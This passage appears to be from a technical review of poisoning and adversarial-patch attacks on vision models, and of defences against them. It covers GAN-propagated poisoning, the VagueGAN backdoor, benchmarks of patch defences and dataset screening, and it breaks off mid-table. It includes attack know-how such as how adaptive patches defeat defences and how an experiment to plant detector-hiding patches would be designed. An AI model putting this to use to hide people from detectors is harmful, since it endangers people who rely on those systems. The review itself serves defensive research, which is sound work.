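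Some researchers expect generated data to clean a dataset, because a generator tends to reproduce the most common features, which are usually harmless. Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this on 3D shapes in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*. Each shape was a cloud of points, like those from a LiDAR scanner. They trained a classifier to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 shapes of each. To poison one class, they randomly deleted half the points from some of its shapes and kept the labels correct.

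In the first scenario, the classifier learned from these shapes directly. In the second, a GAN was trained on the poisoned class, and the classifier learned from the GAN's shapes instead. The training sets were the same size, and the 600 test shapes were clean. The results are averages over five runs of each experiment.

ASR here is the number of extra misses caused by the attack, divided by all 600 test shapes. Only 300 of these belonged to the poisoned class, so ASR could never exceed 50%. In the last two columns, the denominator is those 300 shapes instead.

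| Poisoning rate | ASR without the GAN | ASR with the GAN | Extra share of the class missed, without the GAN | Extra share of the class missed, with the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12.0% | 5.6% | 24.0% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 35.2% |

The GAN made the poisoning three to five times more effective. At the highest poisoning rate, the F1 score was 0.93 without the GAN and 0.79 with it. Lazrag and colleagues also trained a GAN on clean shapes and counted only the additional misses, so the generally poor quality of GAN shapes can't fully explain the difference.

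Their explanation is that the GAN increases the number of poisoned samples, but they don't report how many of the generated shapes had missing points. The damage could have spread in another way. At a poisoning rate of 40%, a classifier trained directly on the data still has many intact shapes to learn from, but a GAN trained on the same data may make all its shapes somewhat sparse or distorted, leaving the classifier with no intact examples of that class.

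Lazrag and colleagues also estimate that the probability of impaired decision-making in a connected vehicle rises from 4% to 13%. They entered the ASR into a model of how faults spread through the vehicle's systems and set some of the model's probabilities by hand, so this estimate is much less certain than the ASR.

The experiment is good evidence that a GAN can pass poison on and make it worse. However, the poison consisted of missing points, which damage recognition in general, rather than a patch or a trigger. The shapes came from computer-aided design models instead of road scans, and the later model was a classifier, not a detector.

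Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, trained a model to outline brain tumours using a mix of real and GAN-made MRI scans. They call the dataset "poisoned" only because it contained synthetic scans; there was no attacker or trigger. The Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1, was 0.894 when a third of the scans were synthetic and 0.747 when five sixths were.

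Li and colleagues' result is still a good reason to use controls. A detector trained on a GAN's images may perform badly just because the images are poor, and only a comparison with a clean GAN can distinguish this from an attack. The effect also varies with the generator. In Lu and colleagues' work, images from a diffusion model improved accuracy.

Pan and colleagues' generator weakened the attack, while Lazrag and colleagues' GAN strengthened it. This apparent conflict probably comes from the kind of poison. Wrong labels contradict the content of a picture, and a generator trained on plenty of correct examples can override a few wrong ones. Missing points don't contradict anything, so training gives the GAN no signal to restore them. A trigger that appears consistently in one class, as in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, also looks like an ordinary feature of that class. A GAN trained on correctly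 labelled people wearing the same patch would therefore be unlikely to remove it, unless the patch was rare or too fine for the GAN to draw.

### VagueGAN

In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claim to show that a GAN can learn a hidden backdoor and pass it on to a diffusion model. They add a third network, PoisonerNet, to the usual generator and discriminator. PoisonerNet makes a faint pattern, *δ*, and adds it to the training image in a random 30% of the training steps. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the pattern can change each value by at most 0.08, or 4% of the full range.

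PoisonerNet's loss is

$$L_P=-\text{BCE}(D(x'),1)+\lambda_1\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\,\text{TV}(\delta)-\lambda_3\,\text{Lap}(\delta)$$

where *x* is the original image, *x′* is the poisoned one and BCE is binary cross-entropy. The second term keeps the two images similar, the third is total variation, and the last rewards fine detail. Faisal and Jhuma explain the first term as encouraging the discriminator to accept the poisoned image as real. With the minus sign, though, minimising the loss does the opposite, and pushes the discriminator to reject it.

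The experiment has more serious problems than this sign. Faisal and Jhuma trained the GAN on a single picture, so the 30% rate means that this picture had a pattern on it in about three out of ten training steps. Training on one image can't show whether a patch in a small share of a large dataset would survive.

They also measured success with their own proxy instead of training another model on the output and testing it with a trigger. A high score on this proxy would not be an ASR in the sense used in the other experiments, because no later model was tested for the attacker's intended error.

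The evidence for transfer to a diffusion model has a further flaw. Faisal and Jhuma passed the GAN's pictures to Stable Diffusion through ControlNet, using Canny edge detection for the clean pictures and Laplacian edge detection for the poisoned ones. The two methods produce different edge maps from the same picture, so any difference in the final images, including the higher visual quality they report for the poisoned ones, could come from the edge detection rather than the poison.

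### The missing whole-chain experiment

No published experiment appears to have traced how a GAN-made patch in synthetic images affects an object detector trained on them. Hershkovitz's four real-world poisoning cases don't include such an incident either.

*AnywhereDoor* (2025) comes close in one respect, because it trains a network that generates triggers together with the detector under attack. Training uses images with altered labels, and the ordinary detection loss updates both networks at every step. One goal is to make the detector miss every object in the image. However, the network generates triggers, not training images, and the attacker has to control the detector's training. *DETOUR* also attacks detectors, but without a compromised generator.

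Results from classifiers are a poor guide to what a full test on object detectors would find, because a detector has to locate objects as well as name them and sees far more background than a classifier does. Dunnett and colleagues found data poisoning alone unreliable in their own tests, and they note that only a few researchers have studied backdoors in object detection.

A convincing experiment would start with a GAN patch that hides people from an existing detector. The researchers would add it to some of the photographs used to train an image generator, generate new street scenes, label them and train a new detector on them. They would then test the detector on film of people wearing the printed patch. They would also need to test a detector trained on images from a clean generator, because the patch might fool that one too. If the patch hid 40% of its wearers from the clean detector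 and 70% from the poisoned one, poisoning would account for only 30 percentage points.

They would also need to put a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog through the same process. If the ordinary picture poisoned the data just as well, using a GAN to make the patch would have added nothing to the poisoning. They could label the same generated scenes twice, once by hand and once with the detector that the patch fools, to show how much of the harm comes from the missing boxes.

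## Defences that find or withstand patches at test time

Some defences cover a patch before the image reaches the detector, and others train the detector to find people despite it. The experiments below tested both kinds on evasion patches, not backdoor triggers.

### Eleven defences under the same conditions

Researchers usually choose their own patches, patch sizes and positions when they test a new defence, so in 2025 Zheng and colleagues ran 11 published defences through the same tests. They used 13 attacks to optimise 94 patches against 11 detectors, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from Inria and COCO. They measured AP for "person", ASR, processing time, and how well the area each defence marked as a patch matched the true one.

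The table covers the nine defences that offer no formal guarantee and gives AP in per cent. "Lowest AP" is the worst result across all detectors and hiding attacks.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP with patches | Lowest AP | AP on clean images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Areas unlike clean photographs | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Areas that don't match their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | about 30 s |
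| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training set | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | An extra "patch" class in YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 s |
| Segment and Complete | Patches like those in its training set | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 s |
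| DIFFender | Areas a diffusion model would restore differently | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12.2 s |

Without a defence, AP was 92.7% on clean images and, according to Zheng and colleagues, averaged 30.7% on images with patches. The 30.7% average is hard to reconcile with their results for individual attacks, five of which left AP at 52% on average. On these five, the best defences raised AP by about 25 points, compared with 46 points in the overall figures.

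The average scores of the top three defences are within a point of each other, too close to really separate them. NutNet has the best worst-case result and is fast enough for many live systems, but it lowers AP on clean images by more than three points. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024) introduced NutNet, a defence against both patches that hide objects and patches that create false ones. NutNet divides the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns to rebuild only clean photographs well. A badly rebuilt block probably contains part of a patch, so NutNet covers it.

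NAPGuard marked the patches most accurately, while NutNet was only average. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a defence by how well the detector works afterwards, not by how accurately it finds patches. A roughly placed mask may stop a patch from working, but a mask that also covers the person harms detection.

Shared tests of this kind are still uncommon. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that benchmark datasets of patches are limited and that several researchers have built their own.

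A defence also has to withstand an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the patch to defeat both it and the detector. Zheng and colleagues report that the inventors of only five of the defences had discussed such attacks on their own method. They repeated those five attacks, designed new ones for the rest, and found that most of the defences became much less effective.

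### Segment and Complete

Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, trained a separate network to find patches. It handles an image in three steps:

1. A segmenter, which gives a value to every pixel, marks the pixels that probably belong to a patch.
2. A shape-completion program extends these marks to cover a whole square.
3. The program paints the marked area black and passes the image to the detector.

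Liu and colleagues first trained the segmenter on 55,000 images with ready-made patches. They then optimised new patches to fool it, and trained it to find those too.

Shape completion deals with gaps in the segmenter's marks. The program considers every possible square *S* of side *s*, and covers it completely if

$$\frac{d_H(\hat M,S)}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where *M̂* is the set of marked pixels and *d_H* counts the pixels on which *M̂* and *S* disagree. Suppose a patch measures 10 × 10 pixels and *γ* is 0.2. If the segmenter misses 15 of the patch's pixels and wrongly marks three outside it, the two sets disagree on 18 pixels, or 18% of the patch's area. That is below the limit, so the program is guaranteed to cover the whole patch. If the segmenter marks nothing, they disagree on all 100 pixels and the guarantee doesn't apply.

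On COCO, one 100 × 100 patch cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%. With the defence, mAP was 45.0% on patched images and still 49.0% on clean ones. An adaptive attack lowered the patched-image figure only to 44.0%. Most of the resistance to this attack came from training on patches that fooled the segmenter. With neither that training nor shape completion, mAP under the adaptive attack was 18.7%.

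The method relies on new patches resembling the noisy pixel patterns it was trained on, and a GAN patch of a dog doesn't resemble them. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the segmenter in *PAD*, using six GAN patches by Hu and colleagues. It covered at least half of every noisy DPatch square, but it covered at least half of a GAN patch only 6% of the time on average. For five of the six GAN patches, the rate was below 1.5%.

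Zheng and colleagues also found the defence easy to bypass with an adaptive attack, although they say they repeated the original attack. Differences between the patches may explain the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues used one patch per image, made for that image, in a size that the shape-completion program was designed for. Zheng and colleagues used reusable patches, placed one on every person, and penalised sharp changes between pixels.

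### Jedi

Jedi, from 2023, looks for areas of high entropy. Entropy measures how varied the pixels in a small window are:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

where *p_v* is the share of pixels with brightness *v*. A window of a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits. With 16 equally common shades the entropy is 4 bits, and with 256 it is 8.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes Jedi, which slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position. Jedi keeps the highest values, uses an autoencoder to fill in the rest of the patch's outline, and paints over the area with colours from its surroundings. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version that also raises an alarm if the model's output changes once the area is covered. Both versions can be added to an existing system without changing the model.

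The survey reports that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average and reverses up to 94% of successful attacks. It also reports that naturalistic patches have high entropy. Jing and colleagues' results partly support this. Jedi covered at least half of the patch in only 33% of cases, but the rate was the same for Hu and colleagues' GAN patches and Thys and colleagues' pixel-optimised ones, so looking natural gave a patch no extra protection.

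Leaves, crowds and patterned clothes can have high entropy too, so Jedi can mistake them for patches. The cut-off depends on the entropy of typical clean images, and Jing and colleagues had to adjust Jedi's settings for some patches. A mistaken mask can cover part of a person, which may be why Jedi lowered AP on clean images by almost five points in Zheng and colleagues' test.

Jedi resisted the adaptive attack better than most defences because lowering a patch's entropy to evade it also weakens the patch's effect on the detector. But even before the attacker adapts, Jedi's average AP is only 59%, which leaves many people undetected.

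### PAD

Jing and colleagues looked for properties that any patch should have, whatever it looks like. One, which they call semantic independence, is that the surroundings don't help to predict the patch's contents. The other, spatial heterogeneity, is that the patch's image quality differs from that of the rest of the photograph. Their defence, PAD, needs no examples of patches.

PAD measures semantic independence by comparing each small window with its neighbours above, below, left and right. The comparison uses mutual information, which is the uncertainty about one window that disappears once the other is known:

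$$I(A;B)=H(A)-H(A\mid B)$$

Suppose every pixel is either black or white, with equal probability. If each pixel in one window always matches the corresponding pixel in the next, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the windows are unrelated, it is 0. A patch should therefore share little information with its surroundings. (The published formulas keep the areas with the highest mutual information, which seems to be the wrong way round, and Jing and colleagues don't explain this.)

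PAD finds differences in quality by resaving the image as a JPEG at several compression levels and measuring how much each pixel changes. An area already compressed at about the same level changes little, so a patch from another source stands out.

PAD combines the two maps with equal weight, then keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated dots to get the suspicious area. It also runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that outlines every region in an image. If more than half of a region lies in the suspicious area, PAD paints the whole region black.

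The table shows mAP on the Inria photographs, averaged over the six GAN patches.

| Detector | No defence | Segment and Complete | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 65.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 58.9 | 83.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 86.0 |
| YOLOv5s | 34.8 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 62.9 |

PAD was clearly the best of the four, and it lowered mAP on clean images by less than half a point. PAD covered at least half of the GAN patch in 66% of cases, compared with 79% for the pixel-optimised patches.

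A digital GAN patch has both properties PAD looks for. Its content, such as a dog's face, is semantically independent of the shirt around it, and it comes from a different source than the photograph. A printed patch keeps the first property but largely loses the second, because the camera records and compresses the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that quality differences are weaker in physical attacks. An ordinary picture on a shirt is also semantically independent, so PAD may cover harmless pictures too.

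PAD had mixed results against printed patches. Jing and colleagues filmed nine printed patches, including the six GAN ones, and selected 1,100 images in which the attack worked relatively well. On these images, PAD protected YOLOv8n better than Jedi or Segment and Complete did. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels, and many other defences outperformed PAD. PAD found the patches but often mistook people for patches and painted them out as well. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of driving scenes, PAD similarly mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches.

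Jing and colleagues did not try an adaptive attack in their main experiments. Zheng and colleagues designed one that forced the patch to match its surroundings in content and image quality, and PAD remained largely effective against it. They attribute this to SAM, whose complexity makes it hard for an attacker to obtain useful gradients.

That may be only a partial obstacle. The evolution strategy that Lapid and colleagues used to search BigGAN doesn't need gradients, so an attacker could in principle run it against PAD and the detector together. But PAD takes 30 seconds per image, so testing 110,000 candidate patches on one photograph each would take about 38 days on one machine. Zheng and colleagues don't report a search of this kind.

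### NAPGuard

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *NAPGuard* specifically to defend against naturalistic patches. They trained an object detector with one class, "patch", and assumed that the features that fool a detector are mostly in an image's high frequencies, the fine detail and sharp edges. In a naturalistic patch, this detail looks more like the surrounding scene, so the patch is harder to find.

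During training, NAPGuard therefore learns from each image *x* and a sharpened copy of it, *x* − ∇²*x*, where ∇² is the Laplacian, a filter that responds to edges. Sharpening makes the fine detail of the patch and its surroundings more alike. The training loss is

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_d(x)+\alpha L_d(x-\nabla^2x)+\beta\,\lVert F(x)-F(x-\nabla^2x)\rVert^2$$

The first two terms penalise errors in finding the patch in each version. The last term penalises differences between the features, *F*, that the network extracts from the two versions, so the network has to rely on features that persist after sharpening.

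At test time, a program uses the image's low frequencies to select areas rich in natural content and blurs them. This is meant to suppress the part of the patch that looks like a dog while preserving the part that fools detectors.

Wu and colleagues report that NAPGuard outperforms earlier methods at finding naturalistic patches by an average of 60 points of AP, measured on boxes around patches, not people. They trained and tested it on their own GAP dataset, which has 25 patches, including nine made with Hu and colleagues' GAN method. NAPGuard can therefore learn from GAN patches directly, unlike Segment and Complete.

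Its accuracy depends heavily on the images. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, its AP for finding patches was 99.5% on Inria but only 43% to 58% on four high-resolution datasets. It often drew too small a box or missed the patch. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its test may not be neutral, but the drop is too large to ignore.

Wu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on their own defence, NAPGuard. Zheng and colleagues added NAPGuard's output to the attacker's loss, which is easy because gradients pass through NAPGuard. They found that, among defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD remained largely unaffected.

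### Why natural-looking patches are harder to remove

Zheng and colleagues' results for individual attacks show how much the type of patch matters. The table gives AP for "person" in per cent.

| Patch | No defence | Segment and Complete | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised, by Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GAN, by Hu and colleagues | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
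| Diffusion, by Lin and colleagues | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

The defences raised AP much less for the GAN and diffusion patches, but those patches also did less damage without a defence. With all four defences, AP was higher with the GAN patch than with the pixel-optimised one, so the pixel-optimised patch was the more effective attack in this test even against a defended detector.

A fairer measure is the share of lost AP that a defence restores, with the clean average of 92.7% counting as full recovery. PAD restored 59% of the AP lost to the pixel-optimised patch and 50% of the AP lost to the GAN patch. The corresponding shares were 69% and 40% for NAPGuard, 65% and 37% for NutNet, and 31% and 0% for Segment and Complete. GAN patches are therefore harder to remove, but the difference is small for PAD, the only one of the four methods that doesn't learn what patches or clean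 images look like.

The GAN patches in this benchmark were also weak. In Hu and colleagues' tests, even a plain grey square left average mAP at 68%, lower than these GAN patches did. The photographs and detectors differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Stronger GAN patches could still give quite different results.

Zheng and colleagues reject the explanation on which NAPGuard is based. They compared the frequencies in natural-looking patches with those in other patches and found little difference in the fine detail. They then used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically, and found that the pixel-optimised patches were close to one another while the GAN and diffusion patches were further away. On this view, a defence misses a GAN patch because it was trained on patches of a different kind.

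One exception, the patch that one attack produced for YOLOv2, supports their explanation. It didn't look natural but was statistically unlike the other patches, and it also got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO.

They also retrained three defences on their larger collection of patches. With the retrained NAPGuard, AP rose from 79.0% to 85.4% for GAN patches and from 71.4% to 85.7% for diffusion patches. However, the training images contained these same patches, so the gain doesn't show that NAPGuard would recognise new patches.

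To test that, Zheng and colleagues kept two clothing attacks out of the training set. NAPGuard's results improved by about 21 points on both, and Segment and Complete's rose from 4.2% to 71.3% on one of them. They report an average gain of 15 points across all three defences, which falls to 12.5 without that one result. Neither attack uses a generator, so it remains unclear whether training on some GAN patches protects against a patch with a new picture or from a new generator.

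### ObjectSeeker's guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a given kind can defeat it on certain objects. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, obtain one by covering large parts of the image without looking for the patch:

1. The program draws a fixed set of evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image.
2. For each line, it covers one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse.
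3. It compares the resulting boxes with those from the full image, and removes duplicates.
4. It merges any boxes that are left and adds them to the detector's output.

If a line passes beside the patch, one of the line's two masks covers the patch completely. The patch's appearance then makes no difference, so a GAN patch has no advantage over random noise. The detector only has to recognise the person from the part that is still visible.

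To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues specify a set of possible patches, such as a single square covering 2% of the image anywhere on the object. A second program checks whether ObjectSeeker would find the object whichever patch from that set is used. If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds even against adaptive attackers, provided their patch is in the set.

"Finding" an object has a loose meaning here. The guarantee is that the output will include a box *b* of the correct class with

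$$\frac{|b_{\text{true}}\cap b|}{|b_{\text{true}}|}>T$$

so the box must cover more than a share *T* of the true one. There is no penalty for a box that is too large, and a box around the whole image would satisfy the condition. This would be enough to tell a car that a pedestrian is somewhere ahead, but not necessarily where.

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against patches covering 1% or 2% of the image. It certified 10 to 40 percentage points more objects than DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence. With a 1% patch far from the object, DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of objects in VOC and 10% in COCO. ObjectSeeker reduced performance on clean images by about 1%, but it needs two extra detector runs for every line.

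A patch on a shirt can easily exceed these sizes. Hu and colleagues' patches covered about 20% of the person's box, so on a person who fills 10% of the image, the patch covers 2% of the image. If the person moves closer to the camera, the patch exceeds the limit. The main guarantee also assumes that the image contains only one patch, which is false if two people in it wear one.

This helps to explain ObjectSeeker's poor results in Jing and colleagues' test, where almost every visible person had a patch. Its average mAP on YOLOv3 was 48.4%, compared with 61.5% without any defence. Zheng and colleagues tested it under conditions closer to its assumptions, with one pixel-optimised patch per image. AP was 32.2% with no defence, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. NutNet's result holds only for the patches in the test, whereas ObjectSeeker gives up some average performance for a guarantee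 about patches that don't exist yet.

### Training a detector to resist patches

Adversarial training, which uses patched images with correct labels, adds no time when the detector runs and does not require finding the patch. In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2021) adapted *Vax-a-Net*, their earlier defence for classifiers, to object detectors.

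They used a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a target class as well as random noise. The detector takes the place of the discriminator. The generator learns to make patches that the detector reports as objects of the target class, and the detector learns to ignore them. The two networks take turns, and the detector's loss is

$$L_D=L(x,y)+L\big(A(G(z,c),x,l,t),\,y\big)$$

where *c* is the target class, *y* the correct labels, and *A* pastes the patch into image *x* at location *l* with transformation *t*. The first term keeps the detector accurate on clean images, and the second penalises errors caused by the patch. The patches covered 5% to 25% of the image.

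These patches create false detections, such as a person where there is only a sticker. They don't hide people, so the results aren't direct evidence about the patches on T-shirts. The generator is designed to produce many different attacks quickly, not to make the patches look like ordinary pictures.

The table shows mAP in per cent for two of the detectors. The "old" patches were pixel-optimised against the detector before its adversarial training, and the "new" patches, which are the adaptive attack, were pixel-optimised against the detector after it.

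| Detector | Clean images | Random noise patch | Old patches | New patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, undefended | 41.8 | 35.1 | 3.9 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, defended | 41.4 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 5.6 |
| Mask R-CNN, undefended | 45.7 | 38.8 | 4.4 | – |
| Mask R-CNN, defended | 45.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 14.9 |

The training almost cancelled the effect of the old patches and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. The new patches were nearly as harmful to Faster R-CNN as the old ones had been before the defence. Mask R-CNN, which had a larger network, kept slightly more of its accuracy. The old patches also worked better when Gittings and colleagues made them with a different technique that gave them other textures, reducing the defended Faster R-CNN's mAP to only 9.7%.

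Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator didn't produce enough different attacks. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *IPG* by making patches faster. The usual method optimises a single patch on all the available images, which took them 49 hours. Their method, Incremental Patch Generation, takes a random sample of about 550 images, optimises the patch for 200 passes, saves it, and continues with a new sample. Each image has the same independent chance of entering a sample, so the samples vary in size as well as content.

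IPG made 25 patches in 113 hours, about 11 times as many per hour as the single-patch method it was compared with. Its patches were a little weaker, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the single patch. ASR here is the share of all objects that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without a patch. Even a patch of random noise had an ASR of 52.5% in the adversarial-training test.

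Lee and colleagues then trained YOLOv5 on a mixture of clean and patched images, half of each, using 50 IPG patches.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on clean images, at an IoU of 0.5 | 65.8% | 65.5% |
| ASR of the patches used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| ASR of patches newly made against the detector | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Training lowered the success of the newly made patches, which are again the adaptive attack, by only about three points. This result shows that the detector mainly learned to cope with the 50 patches in its training set, although Lee and colleagues describe the improvement in robustness as significant.

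Even the 16.2% figure may be too favourable. By COCO's stricter version of mAP, the trained detector scored 75.5% on images with the familiar patches but only 46.8% on clean images. A patch shouldn't make detection easier. One possible explanation is that the patched test images came from the training set, so the detector had already learned the images as well as the patches.

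## Screening training data and models for planted patches

A developer can look for planted patches in a training set before training starts. Covering patches in live images does not address these planted patches. Someone who receives a finished detector can check each incoming image for a trigger or inspect the detector itself for a backdoor.

### How AutoDetect scores an image

After their attack on military detectors, Liezenga and colleagues built a screen for poisoned images called AutoDetect. It needs neither the labels nor a detector, only the images:

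1. An autoencoder, trained on COCO photographs, compresses the image and rebuilds it at 320 × 320 pixels.
2. The program records how far the rebuilt image differs from the original at each pixel.
3. It moves a window of 25 × 25 pixels, called a slice, across the image and averages the errors inside it at every position.
4. It compares the worst slice with slices from clean images.

In symbols, the score of an image *q* and the rule for flagging it are

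$$e(q)=\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i\in s} r_i,\qquad \text{flag } q \text{ if }\ \Phi\!\left(\frac{e(q)-\mu}{\sigma}\right)>t$$

where *rᵢ* is the error at pixel *i*, *s* is a slice, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the slice errors in clean images. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the score to a percentile, and *t* is the threshold. Using the worst slice makes sense because a 25 × 25 patch covers only 0.6% of the image, so it would barely change the average error over the whole picture.

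Liezenga and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with their results. The image has room for 144 non-overlapping slices. If 5% of clean slices exceed the 95th percentile, an average clean image contains about seven of them, and most clean images should raise an alarm. Yet they report 95% accuracy on VOC2007 at this setting. The normal curve may fit the errors badly, or they may have applied the threshold differently from how they describe it.

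### Results on a half-poisoned test set

Their main measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It compares the share of poisoned images caught with the share of clean images wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

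Each test photograph appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the test set was poisoned. The patch was a colourful pattern from a public collection of attack software, pasted at a random position with 80% opacity. MilCivVeh is the set of vehicle photographs from the researchers' attack on military detectors.

| Test images | AutoDetect | PAD | PaDiM |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
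| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.538 |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.725 | 0.555 |

PaDiM finds defects in factory products. Three similar methods did no better than chance on COCO, probably because they are built for data in which all normal images look alike.

The comparison with PAD is less clear-cut than it looks from the figures. PAD is designed to locate and cover patches, so Liezenga and colleagues had to turn its map of suspicious areas into one score per image, and they used the map's highest value. PAD was also so slow that they tested it on only 10% of the COCO images and 25% of the VOC2007 images.

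### Small, faint and low-contrast patches

AutoDetect performs best when the slice and the patch are the same size. The table gives AUROC on COCO for three slice sizes, with all sizes in pixels per side.

| Slice size | Patch of 10 | Patch of 15 | Patch of 20 | Patch of 25 | Patch of 30 | Patch of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.508 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.927 |
| 25 | 0.503 | 0.527 | 0.802 | 0.965 | 0.938 | 0.951 |
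| 40 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.544 | 0.755 | 0.901 | 0.986 |

Averaging explains this pattern. Suppose ordinary pixels have an error of 1 and patch pixels an error of 5. A 25 × 25 patch fills the whole slice, so the average error is 5. A 10 × 10 patch fills only 16% of the slice, so the average is 1.64, and a slice full of leaves could easily score higher. A defender doesn't know the patch size in advance, so 0.965 is a best case.

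In the *BadDet* experiments, Chan and colleagues found that a trigger of 9 × 9 pixels was enough to make detectors report people who weren't there. This contradicts the suggestion by Liezenga and colleagues that very small patches may be too weak to poison a detector. Chan and colleagues also found that lowering the trigger's opacity to 10%, which makes it almost invisible, had little effect on three of their four attacks.

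How easily AutoDetect found a patch also depended on the picture on it. A chessboard was the easiest to find and a banana the hardest, perhaps because the banana picture's white border has little contrast.

Liezenga and colleagues did not train a detector on the images that remained after removing the flagged ones, so their results show how well AutoDetect finds pasted patches, but not whether it prevents a backdoor. They also did not test AutoDetect on photographs of printed patches.

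### When only a few images are poisoned

AUROC doesn't depend on how many images are poisoned, but the meaning of an alarm does. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of 10,000 training images, and a screen catches 90% of the poisoned images but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Of the 1,080 alarms, only one in twelve is right. If 5,000 of the images were poisoned, as in a half-poisoned test set, nine alarms in ten would be right. In general,

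$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

where *π* is the poisoning rate, *c* the share of poisoned images that the screen catches, and *f* the share of clean images that it wrongly flags.

The false alarms may still be acceptable if the developer deletes every flagged image. This removes a tenth of the clean data and leaves ten poisoned images among 8,920, so the poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.11%. Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attack on YOLOv3 had a success rate of 43.9% at a 1% poisoning rate, and would probably be much weaker at 0.11%. The *Checkerboard* attack needed only 0.04%, though it targeted classifiers. A developer who can't spare the data could check the 1,080 flagged images by hand instead of all 10,000.

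The screen is less useful for telling whether anyone has attacked the dataset, which is one of Liezenga and colleagues' aims. A clean dataset would raise about 1,000 alarms, only 80 fewer than the poisoned one. To notice this difference, the developer would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. For MilCivVeh, Liezenga and colleagues had 99 clean reference images. If a developer measured a false-alarm rate of 10% on that many images, the standard error would be about three percentage points, or 300 alarms in 10,000 images.

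### Detector Cleanse

If screening misses a backdoor, an operator can still look for its trigger in each image that the finished detector receives. Chan and colleagues proposed a 
check for this, Detector Cleanse, in the paper that introduced their attacks. The program blends the contents of each box the detector draws with pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time, and records the class probabilities. It then calculates their average entropy, which is low when the detector assigns most of the probability to one class.

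Blending a dog into a picture of a car should lower the detector's confidence that the picture shows a car. If a trigger produced the box, the detector should keep predicting the attacker's class, so the entropy of its prediction stays unusually low. A trigger that hides people weakens the evidence for "person", which raises the entropy. Detector Cleanse therefore flags an image if the average entropy of any box is too low or too high.

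Chan and colleagues tested this on Faster R-CNN with 500 clean and 500 poisoned VOC2007 images. With a limit of 0.3 on either side of the normal entropy, accuracy was 91.0% for object generation, 88.6% for regional misclassification, 87.3% for disappearance and 82.6% for global misclassification.

Their error rates seem lower than they are. In each published result for the attacks in the table below, the accuracy and the two error rates add up to 100%, so the error rates must be shares of all 1,000 images. As shares of the 500 poisoned or 500 clean images, they are twice as high:

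| Attack | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 8.2% | 9.8% |
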